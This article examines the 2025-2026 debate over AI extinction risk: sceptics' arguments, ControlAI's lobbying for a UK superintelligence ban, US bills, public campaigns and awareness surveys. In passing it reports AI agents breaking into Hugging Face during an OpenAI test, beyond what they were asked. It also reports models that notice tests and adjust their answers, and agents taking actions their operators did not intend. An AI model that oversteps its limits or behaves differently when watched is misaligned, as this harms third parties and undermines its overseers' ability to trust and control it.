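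The motives of people on both sides are open to suspicion. Jensen Huang, who called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. A motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight and look for other evidence, but it can't show that either Huang or Amodei is wrong.

### Sceptical researchers

In an essay for Persuasion, a computing veteran attacks the argument behind the warnings. He contends that intelligence is not a single measurable quantity in which machines could overtake people, that programs have helped write programs for decades, and that real improvement processes level off. He finds it preposterous that machines would develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity. He also argues that AI might protect people from pandemics or asteroids, so a ban could lead to deaths.

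Anyone proposing a ban should take the point about benefits seriously, because the lives a technology might save count as well as the lives it might take. The other points are less convincing. As Pachocki has argued, an AI system can be dangerous if it is good enough at certain things, whether or not anyone can give it an overall score. Self-improvement will surely level off, but that could happen well above human ability. The Hugging Face breach complicates both sides' arguments. The agents had not invented their own goal, since OpenAI had set them a test, but they pursued that goal by breaking into another company, which nobody had asked them to do.

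The essayist also finds it reassuring that users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. But Coxon describes models that notice they are being tested and adjust their answers, which is a reason for caution.

Other researchers object more to the warnings than to the argument. Sara Hooker, who runs an AI start-up and used to work at Google DeepMind, asked where Hubinger's 10% came from and considers such predictions imprecise and unhelpful. Hubinger presented the figure as a personal opinion and gave no calculation in the post. Other researchers cannot check an estimate given without reasons, so they can only decide how far to trust the person who made it.

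Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, credits the AI safety movement with remarkable foresight. He once dismissed Amodei's prediction that AI would take over the work of software engineers, and now AI writes his code. But he warns that being right about recent trends doesn't make people right about more speculative matters, and that a decade of success can give them something like a god complex. The forecasting tournament supports his caution, since accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risks.

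The philosopher Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University used to argue for concentrating on AI's more immediate harms, partly because the industry might never build anything powerful enough to damage civilisation by itself. Recent progress has made him less confident of that. He now thinks unruly AI agents acting independently could cause chaos within a year or two, although human extinction still seems to him too extreme a prediction.

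## Persuading legislators

Few legislators can judge whether Evan Hubinger or his critics are right, so they depend on people who offer to explain. In Britain, researchers at the Cambridge centre sent written advice to a House of Lords committee that had asked for it. ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, approaches members of both houses on its own initiative and asks them to support a ban on superintelligence.

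### Written evidence to the House of Lords

When a parliamentary committee opens an inquiry, it publishes a list of questions that anyone may answer. The Lords committee on risk planning asked what an extreme risk is, how the government can identify as many risks as possible, and how well departments reduce them. Avin and colleagues replied for the Cambridge centre, asking the committee to make sure that any government process for assessing risks could also handle global catastrophic and existential ones, which are harder to assess than floods or terrorist attacks.

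They recommended dividing a risk, as the centre does, into a critical system, a means of spread and a failure of prevention. In their example of a pandemic, the critical system is the human body, the disease spreads through transport and human contact, and prevention fails because nobody identifies and contains the disease in time.

The division also draws attention to causes that a list of hazards leaves out. The researchers wrote that an earthquake becomes a risk only if people build infrastructure that it can destabilise. For a new technology, they wanted officials to ask whether competition makes companies or states more likely to deploy it unsafely.

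The centre asked for regular, formal and transparent foresight exercises that look across different kinds of risk as well as within each one. It described a method in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and make estimates, which the organisers then combine. It also used a "red team" to make the scenarios for biotechnology and the misuse of AI more varied and creative. These exercises still produce judgements, which have all the weaknesses of the extinction forecasts.

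The centre recommended improving resilience by investing in systems that many different disasters would strain, such as power, food and information sharing. Its one recommendation beyond assessment and preparation was that Britain take an early lead in seeking international bans on military uses of AI, especially those involving nuclear forces. The centre gave no probability to support this recommendation.

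### What the government took up

The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021. It recommended an office for preparedness and resilience under a government chief risk officer, a national risk assessment that looked further ahead than two years, and more openness with the public. The government adopted some of these recommendations. In 2022 it created a resilience directorate and a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement. It also lengthened the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years.

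These changes would be hard to trace to the centre's submission, because the committee heard from many other witnesses, the government had also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method, and Covid-19 had just given every department a reason to think about resilience. The centre's request about existential risks has had less visible success, since the National Risk Register still leaves out highly unlikely extremes.

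Asking for better assessment has a weakness, because a government can agree, appoint new officials and publish new documents without ever assessing the risk of extinction. But outsiders can read the written evidence, and because the government normally has to reply to a committee's recommendations, they can also see which ones it rejected.

### ControlAI's campaign in Westminster

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group's main web page, says that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. Since November 2024, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Those who agree with its campaign can add their names to a public list. The group also helps people write to their representatives, and partly credits thousands of these messages for the number of names on its British list.

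The briefings, letters and list probably reinforce one another. A member hears the argument in private, then receives letters from voters about it and can see that respected colleagues have already signed. The British list includes the former Conservative AI minister Viscount Camrose, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones.

The parliamentary record confirms that ControlAI works closely with some members. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) reproduces a Lords debate in which the Labour peer Lord Hunt thanked the group for its support, then asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports that the technology minister Liz Lloyd replied that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing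 and deploying AI.

California Insider reported more than 100 supporters in the British Parliament in December 2025. By August 2026, ControlAI claimed more than 125, a little under a tenth of the members of both houses. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members signed a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September.

| Date | Text | Main request | British parliamentarians |
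|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Campaign statement | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | More than 100 |
| August 2026 | Campaign statement | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | More than 125 |
| 11 September 2026 | Letter to the prime minister | A ban on superintelligence and an international agreement | More than 70 |

ControlAI's website presents the 125 signers as backing its campaign to prevent extinction. But the statement's main request is for binding regulation, which a legislator could want for many reasons, and not all of the signers support a ban. They did accept more than a general call for rules, because the statement also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".

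ControlAI's totals don't show how often a briefing wins a supporter. It claims at least 155 supporters in Britain and Canada, which is 39% of the 400 legislators briefed, but the 400 also include Americans and Germans. Some supporters may have signed because of a constituent's letter and never had a briefing. A more useful conversion rate would be the share of briefed British members who signed afterwards, published with the number who turned down a meeting.

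### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

ControlAI also gives legislators texts they can introduce. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal, made with the Labour MP Alex Sobel, to let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch.

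ControlAI then wrote a whole bill, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can displace, circumvent or otherwise defeat the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

Since nobody can test a system that does not exist, the draft also regulates what it calls precursors. These include computing power and four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Another precursor is automated AI research in which the AI system sets goals or methods that no person has approved at each important stage. The draft prohibits intentional work on this outright.

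Under the draft, a person who intentionally or recklessly works towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intending the work to bring benefits would not be a defence.

Under the rule on recklessness, a prosecutor has to show a "substantial risk" that the work could help produce superintelligence, but a court would presume this risk if the work had materially improved one of the four skills. The prosecutor would then need a measurement of the system's ability, which experts can make, rather than an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This makes the law easier to enforce, but it could also catch a company whose general-purpose model had become better at hacking because it had become better at programming.

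UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists "Artificial superintelligence" as a Ten Minute Rule motion in the Commons on 8 September 2026. The procedure gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a bill and ask permission to introduce it. In his speech, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel said that no company, government or individual knew how to keep superintelligence under control.

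Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. That debate seems not to have taken place, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes one planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, planned to call for binding rules and international cooperation. Such a debate can put pressure on ministers but cannot make law.

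Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual member and not government policy. A few such bills have changed the country, but the one that legalised abortion in 1967 succeeded because the government gave it parliamentary time. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that Burnham's government has said a ban is not the "right approach", though it is considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel's bill is therefore very unlikely to become law, but it could still lead ministers to adopt parts of it, and other legislatures could copy it.

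### The proposal from Sanders and Casar

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar proposal on 3 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out actions disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

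The first definition is much broader than the British one. A system could match people at many kinds of mental work without being able to defeat an army, and a lawyer might argue that some existing models already meet the first definition. The American proposal would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar complained in the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office that cutting-edge AI was less regulated than the average food truck.

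Reports differ on whether Sanders has introduced the bill. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says he introduced it on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says only that he announced it. Pinsent Masons, writing after Sobel's speech on 8 September, cites a report that Sanders was expected to introduce it in the coming weeks. Either way, the proposal was at the start of the legislative process. To become law, it would have to pass both houses of Congress, and then the president would have to sign it or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

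Pinsent Masons considers this unlikely because the Trump administration and the Republican majority favour rapid AI development. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a narrower bill from a Democrat and a Republican, may have a better chance. According to Common Dreams, it would direct the government's standards institute to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. It would burden companies much less and do little to prevent one from building superintelligence.

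### Who can claim the credit

ControlAI was already campaigning for a ban when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says that the UK bill "follows" this and similar incidents. The bill was introduced after the break-in but planned before it. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, online by May, already said that lawmakers would soon introduce it. The break-in therefore can't explain why the bill exists, and ControlAI deserves much of the credit for its wording.

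The group's influence on the letter of 11 September is harder to judge. Sobel presented his bill on the same day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, and the letter followed three days later. Miotti himself wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Coxon's warning had woken lawmakers up. But few groups could collect more than 70 signatures in three days, including those of 15 former ministers, without already knowing many of the signers. Even if Coxon's warning created the opportunity, the group's earlier briefings probably made it possible to use it.

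In their own explanations, ministers mainly cite events and official advice. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in December 2025, Narayan acknowledged great uncertainty about superintelligence but said that its possibility must be taken seriously. On 16 July, days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, the government was answering questions about AI legislation by promising a bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

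The government's tone had changed by 7 September. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had reported incidents in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators did not intend. He also cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The next day, the government still refused to support Sobel's bill.

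Burnham went further on 30 November, calling for urgent international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wanted developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks, but he did not propose a ban.

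Several people and organisations can claim some credit for this change. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Burnham praised Narayan for greatly improving everyone's understanding of AI. He also said that a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI tools. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) notes that his committee's report had set out many of the same principles a fortnight earlier. PauseAI UK (2026) says it helped organise a parliamentary debate in December 2025 and coordinated a letter from more than 60 politicians.

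Even the Lords debates early in the year had causes other than ControlAI's lobbying. Lord Fairfax's question for the 8 January debate, which the House of Lords Library reproduced, cited a warning from the head of the security service MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control. But ministers have a reason to name their own advisers instead of a lobby group, so their silence about ControlAI does not show that it had no influence.

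Comparing members within one parliament would show the effect of ControlAI's invitations better than comparing countries, because the same incidents made news everywhere and ControlAI works in several countries. Suppose there are 200 members the group has not yet approached, and it randomly chooses 100 of them to invite first. If 20 of those sign within three months and only 5 of the others do, the invitations have probably won about 15 extra supporters, since both halves would have seen the same news. The comparison would understate the effect if invited members persuaded uninvited colleagues to sign, and it would measure only signatures, which are much easier to obtain than changes in the law.

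It may also be a mistake to divide the credit into shares, because a law, if one eventually results, may have needed both the break-in and ControlAI's proposal. The break-in made ministers pay attention but left open what they should do. ControlAI had a proposal ready but had not persuaded the government to adopt it.

### Deciding without a probability

The Cambridge researchers argued that the government should improve its methods because the numbers were missing. ControlAI argues that the possible loss is large enough to justify prohibiting superintelligence now. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same case, calling it common sense to prevent the technology outright when leading scientists warn that it could cause extinction.

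A ban still depends on a rough probability, because it has costs. Suppose a worldwide ban would halve the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, but would cost 10 million lives by delaying medical discoveries. The ban would break even if the chance of extinction were:

10,000,000 ÷ (½ × 8,000,000,000) = 0.25%

The AI experts' estimate of 3% in the 2022 tournament is well above this threshold, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is slightly above it. On these assumptions, both groups should support the ban. But if the delay cost 100 million lives, the threshold would rise to 2.5%, and the superforecasters should oppose it.

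Miotti replies that a ban would have few drawbacks because it would prohibit only superintelligence and allow other AI to develop. That would lower the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a ban and make the exact figure less important. However, ControlAI's draft also restricts precursor skills and automated research, which might help to produce new medicines as well as superintelligence. The ban's drawbacks would therefore depend on how broadly regulators and courts applied those restrictions.

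Miotti argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a ban in Britain alone would remove only the risk from work done there. That risk matters somewhat, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the leading companies are American. The draft bill would therefore also require the British government to seek an international agreement. Sobel makes the same argument in an article on PoliticsHome.

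The AI Security Institute told Burnham, in a letter he read to MPs, that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. It believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it remained "highly uncertain". The institute gave no probability of extinction, but it stated the direction of the danger separately from its low confidence, much as Beard and colleagues had recommended. It could also draw on tests of existing systems, which the Cambridge researchers did not have when they wrote to the Lords.

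## Campaigns aimed at the general public

Several groups have tried to reach the voters that legislators answer to. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, argues that politicians fear public opinion, especially being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. It believes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't consider the issue extremely important.

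The main campaigns of 2025 and 2026 went about this in very different ways:

| Campaign | Main message | Messenger | Channel | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Superintelligence would kill everyone | Two researchers | Book | Halt development worldwide |
| Protect What's Human, February 2026 | AI threatens childhood, work and human control | Narrators, a bereaved mother | Video advertisements | Regulate AI |
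| Team Human, October 2026 | AI is outrunning human control | Online video creators | Their own channels | Sign a call for a global slowdown |
| Do Not Accept, November 2026 | AI will very likely kill everyone | A research institute | Film, website, street advertising | Sign a refusal |
| PauseAI UK march, November 2026 | AI could cause extinction | Supporters | London streets | Pause and regulate advanced AI |

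Their budgets were just as different. The Protect What's Human advertisements cost $8 million, roughly sixty times what PauseAI UK spends in a year (about £100,000, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*). On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of American political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has raised more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

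### Extinction in plain words

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which until about 2022 concentrated on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) explained that it had since turned to raising the alarm. It hoped to raise $6 million and received just over $1.8 million. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller.

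The book's central claim, like its title, is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They write little about when that might happen. To turn their claim into a forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely it is that someone will build such a system. A reader who fully accepts the claim and sees a 30% chance that anyone will build one this century would put the chance of extinction from it at 30%. A reader who expects governments to agree on a ban might put it at 5%.

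MIRI's advertisements of November 2026 imitate the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, lists five terms that AI companies have supposedly signed everybody up to. The first is that AI systems are already escaping control, and the site gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The others are that nobody understands how these systems work, that companies keep breaking their safety commitments, that the technology "will very likely kill everyone", and that companies can't stop because a rival might build it first. Visitors can sign a refusal.

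MIRI has good evidence for some of these terms. It quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development it could not make safe, and cites a report that the company dropped the promise in 2026. The evidence for "very likely" is weaker. The first item under that heading is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which people could sign without thinking extinction was likely. To show that nobody understands AI, MIRI quotes an engineer who credited his design's success to "divine benevolence" in a technical paper, apparently as a joke.

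MIRI planned to show its film in cinemas and advertise on the streets of New York, according to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Many of the forum's users share MIRI's fears, but they disagreed about the film. rcc thought an emotional appeal was a good idea but that this one was badly made. In rcc's view, the film makes viewers feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, then calls for opposition to superintelligence without explaining the connection. rcc also objected that the film doesn't define superintelligence, when most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots.

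Another user replied that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments follow. A third thought any advertising was better than none, since a danger that nobody advertises looks like one few people care about. That is a reasonable defence of a film meant to draw attention to the danger, but a viewer who has never heard the argument still has to visit the website to find it.

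### Children, work and songs

The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs quotes scripts from advertisements that the institute ran four months later. In one, a narrator asks whether young Americans will still have the friendships, teachers and first dates that shaped older people. In another, a narrator talks about the hands that built America. The quoted lines don't mention superintelligence or extinction. The closing text is an appeal to regulate AI that doesn't name a law.

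The campaign's message also came from Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son took his own life following long conversations with a chatbot. She later settled out of court. Unlike a researcher who warns of extinction, she speaks with the authority of experience about a harm that has already happened to her family.

The Center for AI Safety recruited video creators for Team Human, a campaign whose launch it supported on 3 October 2026. The creators asked their followers to sign a statement that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it". The statement calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the center plans to deliver the signatures to legislators. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total, but that figure counts a person once for each creator they follow, and many subscribers never watch a given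 video.

That evening the center and HiiiWAV, a technology incubator in Oakland, announced the winners of a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes. HiiiWAV's co-founder said that a policy paper can describe what AI might do, but a song makes people feel it. First prize went to a folk song about what people lose when machines make art, second prize to one about handing over more and more of one's life to AI, and third prize to one about building something that nobody can control. The order suggests that musicians feel the first two concerns more readily than the third. The center then held an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators and media executives.

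Other groups have trained creators to talk about AI. In April 2026 *The Washington Post* reported on an eight-week fellowship in the San Francisco Bay Area, in an article summarised by the Italian site MeteoWeb (2026). The participants usually made videos about subjects such as romance novels, climate change and new gadgets. The organisers wanted them to explain to a general audience why a superintelligent machine might kill people. Groups worried about extinction also used sponsored posts and worked with established presenters such as Hank Green.

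Followers may trust a familiar creator more than a stranger from a research institute, and creators know how to hold attention. But creators usually can't check the technical claims. If twenty of them learned the argument on the same course, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what the course presented. Followers who don't know about the course could easily mistake that agreement for twenty independent judgements.

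Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, goes further. Writing about a documentary on AI, she describes a "well-oiled machine" behind the panic and quotes another critic's complaint that extraordinary claims about extinction need extraordinary evidence, a standard similar to the one Carl Sagan set himself. The campaigns are organised, and the groups are open about much of this. Her complaint about evidence is more serious, because professional organisers can promote a true claim as easily as a false one.

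### The marches in London

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. On 28 February 2026 the group marched with other organisations, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns against technology companies' control of AI. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes a mixed programme in which PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk and another speaker was a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple.

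PauseAI (2026) put attendance at the protest at more than 300 and called it the largest ever to focus specifically on AI. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that she had marched with thousands. PauseAI's figure is more believable because, as an organiser, it had good reason to report a larger crowd if there was one.

PauseAI UK marched again on 21 November, from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports "hundreds" of marchers, as does Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, which draws on interviews by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. A correspondent for the Russian agency TASS estimated that there were about 1,000 marchers, most of them young, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*. These figures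 come from outside the campaign, but neither agency explained how it counted. The march was probably larger than February's, though "hundreds" could also mean 300.

The group claims that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February, that rate would give, nearly nine months later:

300 × 2<sup>8.75/7</sup> ≈ 710

Both press estimates are compatible with that. MIRI asks Americans to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others pledge too, so that nobody risks marching alone. If a crowd of 710 kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 100,000 in just over four years.

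*One year of PauseAI UK* treats the doubling as evidence that a mass movement is possible. Its explanation is that people start to worry at different levels of AI capability, so more of them worry as the technology improves. If so, the crowds might have grown almost as fast with much less organising. The news also helped. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), a local press article, reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the stories about rogue agents. Joseph Miller, the group's director, said that the message had suddenly clicked.

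No campaign had paid for that publicity or could have planned it. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, it is unclear why Coxon's warning spread so much further than similar ones from Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo when he left OpenAI in 2024. Possible reasons are the Hugging Face attack and a recent breakthrough by AI in mathematics. Warnings can also change as they spread. Foot's report refers to a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, which combines Evan Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Miller accepted the number and called it "somewhat optimistic" if there was no pause.

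### Which danger to name first

People who fear extinction disagree about whether a campaign should begin with it. MIRI, 80,000 Hours and ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, among others, say it should. Their best argument is that AI companies could accept the remedies for other concerns about AI and still build superintelligence. A parent who worries about chatbots may be satisfied with age limits, and a worker who worries about redundancy may want retraining or a tax on automation. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people who write to their representatives to name extinction or loss of control directly, so that officials don't lump these risks in with broader concerns about AI.

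For the same reason, Miotti rejects weaker remedies that some of his allies accept. He argues that slowing AI down would do nothing about the threat, because a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if it arrived later. That claim is too strong, since extra time would help a great deal if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems, or if governments used it to agree on the ban he wants. But he is right that delay alone doesn't remove the danger, and people who had heard only about the speed of AI development might think the problem was solved once it slowed.

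Being candid may also build trust in the long run. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI accepted that blunt statements might lead people to discount it or stop inviting it, but hoped to keep a reputation as "straight shooters". *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lends some support to this from the opposing side. It strongly disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but expresses respect for them, and objects instead to groups that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI.

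The argument for starting with nearer harms is that campaigns need many supporters, and most people act on things they can picture. Transformer describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, some with placards that only insiders would understand. One of the movement's carefully hedged demands was that company heads commit to pausing if everyone else did. Meanwhile, millions of Americans were already anxious about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people feel these things now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

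On this view, the nearer harms are a way to raise the larger subject. Someone who objects to a few companies deciding who keeps a job may also object to them deciding whether to risk everyone's life. A regulator created to protect children from chatbots could later acquire the staff and legal powers to inspect the most dangerous models, but it could also spend its whole budget on chatbots. Many AI safety advocates have feared that everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation altogether.

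Suppose an advertisement about extinction persuades 20 viewers in 1,000 to support a ban on superintelligence, and one about children and work persuades 60 in 1,000 to support tighter rules. The second advertisement wins more support for a ban only if more than a third of those 60 would also support one. Survey experiments can estimate how many people each message persuades, but the choice between them also depends on the campaign's goal. A group that wants a regulator of any kind should prefer the second advertisement, however many of the 60 would support a ban.

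The campaigns combine warnings about extinction with other concerns. MIRI's list of terms starts with the Hugging Face attack, which people can picture because it happened, and only reaches extinction at the fourth term. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have each warned of extreme dangers in one campaign and talked about childhood or music in another. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since someone can care about both, but it would be if an organisation hid its main reason for wanting a law from the people whose support it asked for.

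British campaigners marched together in February but called separate marches for the autumn. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to gather outside the BBC on 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK met nearby. In the invitation, the group objects to misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, and calls for democratic control over AI, but it doesn't mention extinction.

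Some opponents of the extinction message don't fear extinction at all, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter to them. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, calls for clear government standards for AI and for independent experts to test the most powerful systems. It argues that talk of extinction may drown out the sober discussion needed to achieve this. After Coxon's resignation, however, politicians who had been slow to act on AI began to discuss several kinds of regulation, including narrower bills unrelated to a ban.

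### Doom and despair

People who believe that catastrophe is certain may give up, or may decide that any means of preventing it is justified. Campaigners who fear extinction worry about the first reaction. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a former teacher on MIRI's staff calls apathy an old "nemesis" and counts the belief that nobody can do anything as part of it. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who used to work in communications at the British government's AI Security Institute, argued in a 2025 post against spreading the idea that the situation is "totally hopeless". Shapira (2026) lists the post alongside an interview with her and an invitation to PauseAI UK's march against extinction.

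None of the main campaigns tells people that doom is certain whatever they do. The book's title begins with "if", and MIRI calls an international pause the best chance of survival. Miller told Foot that he did not expect humanity to go extinct, because people would realise the danger and stop. But a reader who accepts the title and thinks that governments will never agree on a pause will conclude that everyone is going to die. Peter Sandman's account of how people shut out a fear they can do nothing about applies to that reader. Campaigners can reduce the problem by asking ordinary people to do things that are within their power and might work. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which more than 90% of American congressional staff said that a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help to sway an undecided member. The figure is self-reported, but contacting a member of Congress is a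 first step that a frightened person can take.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about death, destiny and the existential risk from AI. Over about two years, he had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. These details come from reports and allegations made in the days after his arrest, not from court findings.

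PauseAI responded that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Other people in the AI safety movement also quickly condemned the attack.

Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear and anger into political action. It argues that a young man who believes everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence might see burning down an executive's house as the lesser evil. That reasoning fails even for someone who accepts the premise, because several companies in at least two countries are trying to build the technology, and a fire at one man's house would not stop them. Violence would also discredit the people asking governments for a treaty, though a desperate person may not think that far ahead.

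If the reports about his posts are accurate, the suspect had read about extinction and taken it seriously, but the reports don't show that the campaigns made him violent. Anyone could join the chat server, and a person already drawn to violence might look for a cause that seems to excuse it. Anger at AI executives also isn't confined to people who fear extinction. Many people who cheered the attack on social media came from outside the movement, and Transformer compares them to the admirers of the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Within two days police arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house, and they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect. A movement built on resentment of billionaires could also attract violent people.

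A single case can show that someone who heard a message may have later committed violence, but not how often this happens or whether the message caused it. Finding out would require comparing similar people who had and had not heard the message, and attacks are too rare for an ordinary survey to detect. Suppose a campaign reaches 10 million people and makes one in a million of them violent. A random survey of 10,000 of those people would have about a 99% chance of including none of the ten who became violent. Neither a reassuring survey nor a single arrest would therefore be good evidence of how dangerous a campaign is.

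## What experiments and polls show about the effect of warnings

Surveys can detect the more common effects of a campaign, such as changes in what people know, what they fear or what they want from their government, but not rare acts of violence. Most researchers who have tested warnings about AI questioned people within minutes of the message, and some work for groups that issue such warnings.

### Naming AI without being asked about it

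The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risk, has repeatedly asked Americans since December 2022 to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people who write "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk from AI, but not those who write only "technology". The Observatory recruits about 300 adults each time through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

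| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| 2026 | 24% |

The Observatory gave no exact date for the last result, but described itself at the time as more than five years old. It began work in 2021, so the survey dates from 2026.

With 300 people, a result of 24% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Chance could explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the whole rise from 7% to 24%. The sample is a bigger worry, because people who answer surveys for money are not typical of the country. Many researchers also use Prolific to ask about AI, so its members may think of AI more readily than other people would.

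The Observatory calls the method rough because some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. It puts little weight on the 24% figure alone and more on the upward trend.

One reader objected that a person can know the argument about AI and still consider nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more probable. That person counts as unaware under the survey question, so the question partly measures belief, and true awareness is probably higher than 24%. The Observatory accepted the point but doubted that it made much difference, since few people have three other serious worries about extinction. Another reader thought that an awareness campaign was nearly complete if a quarter of the public put AI in their top three. The Observatory is less satisfied, and thinks a majority is still unlikely to support rules aimed specifically at preventing extinction.

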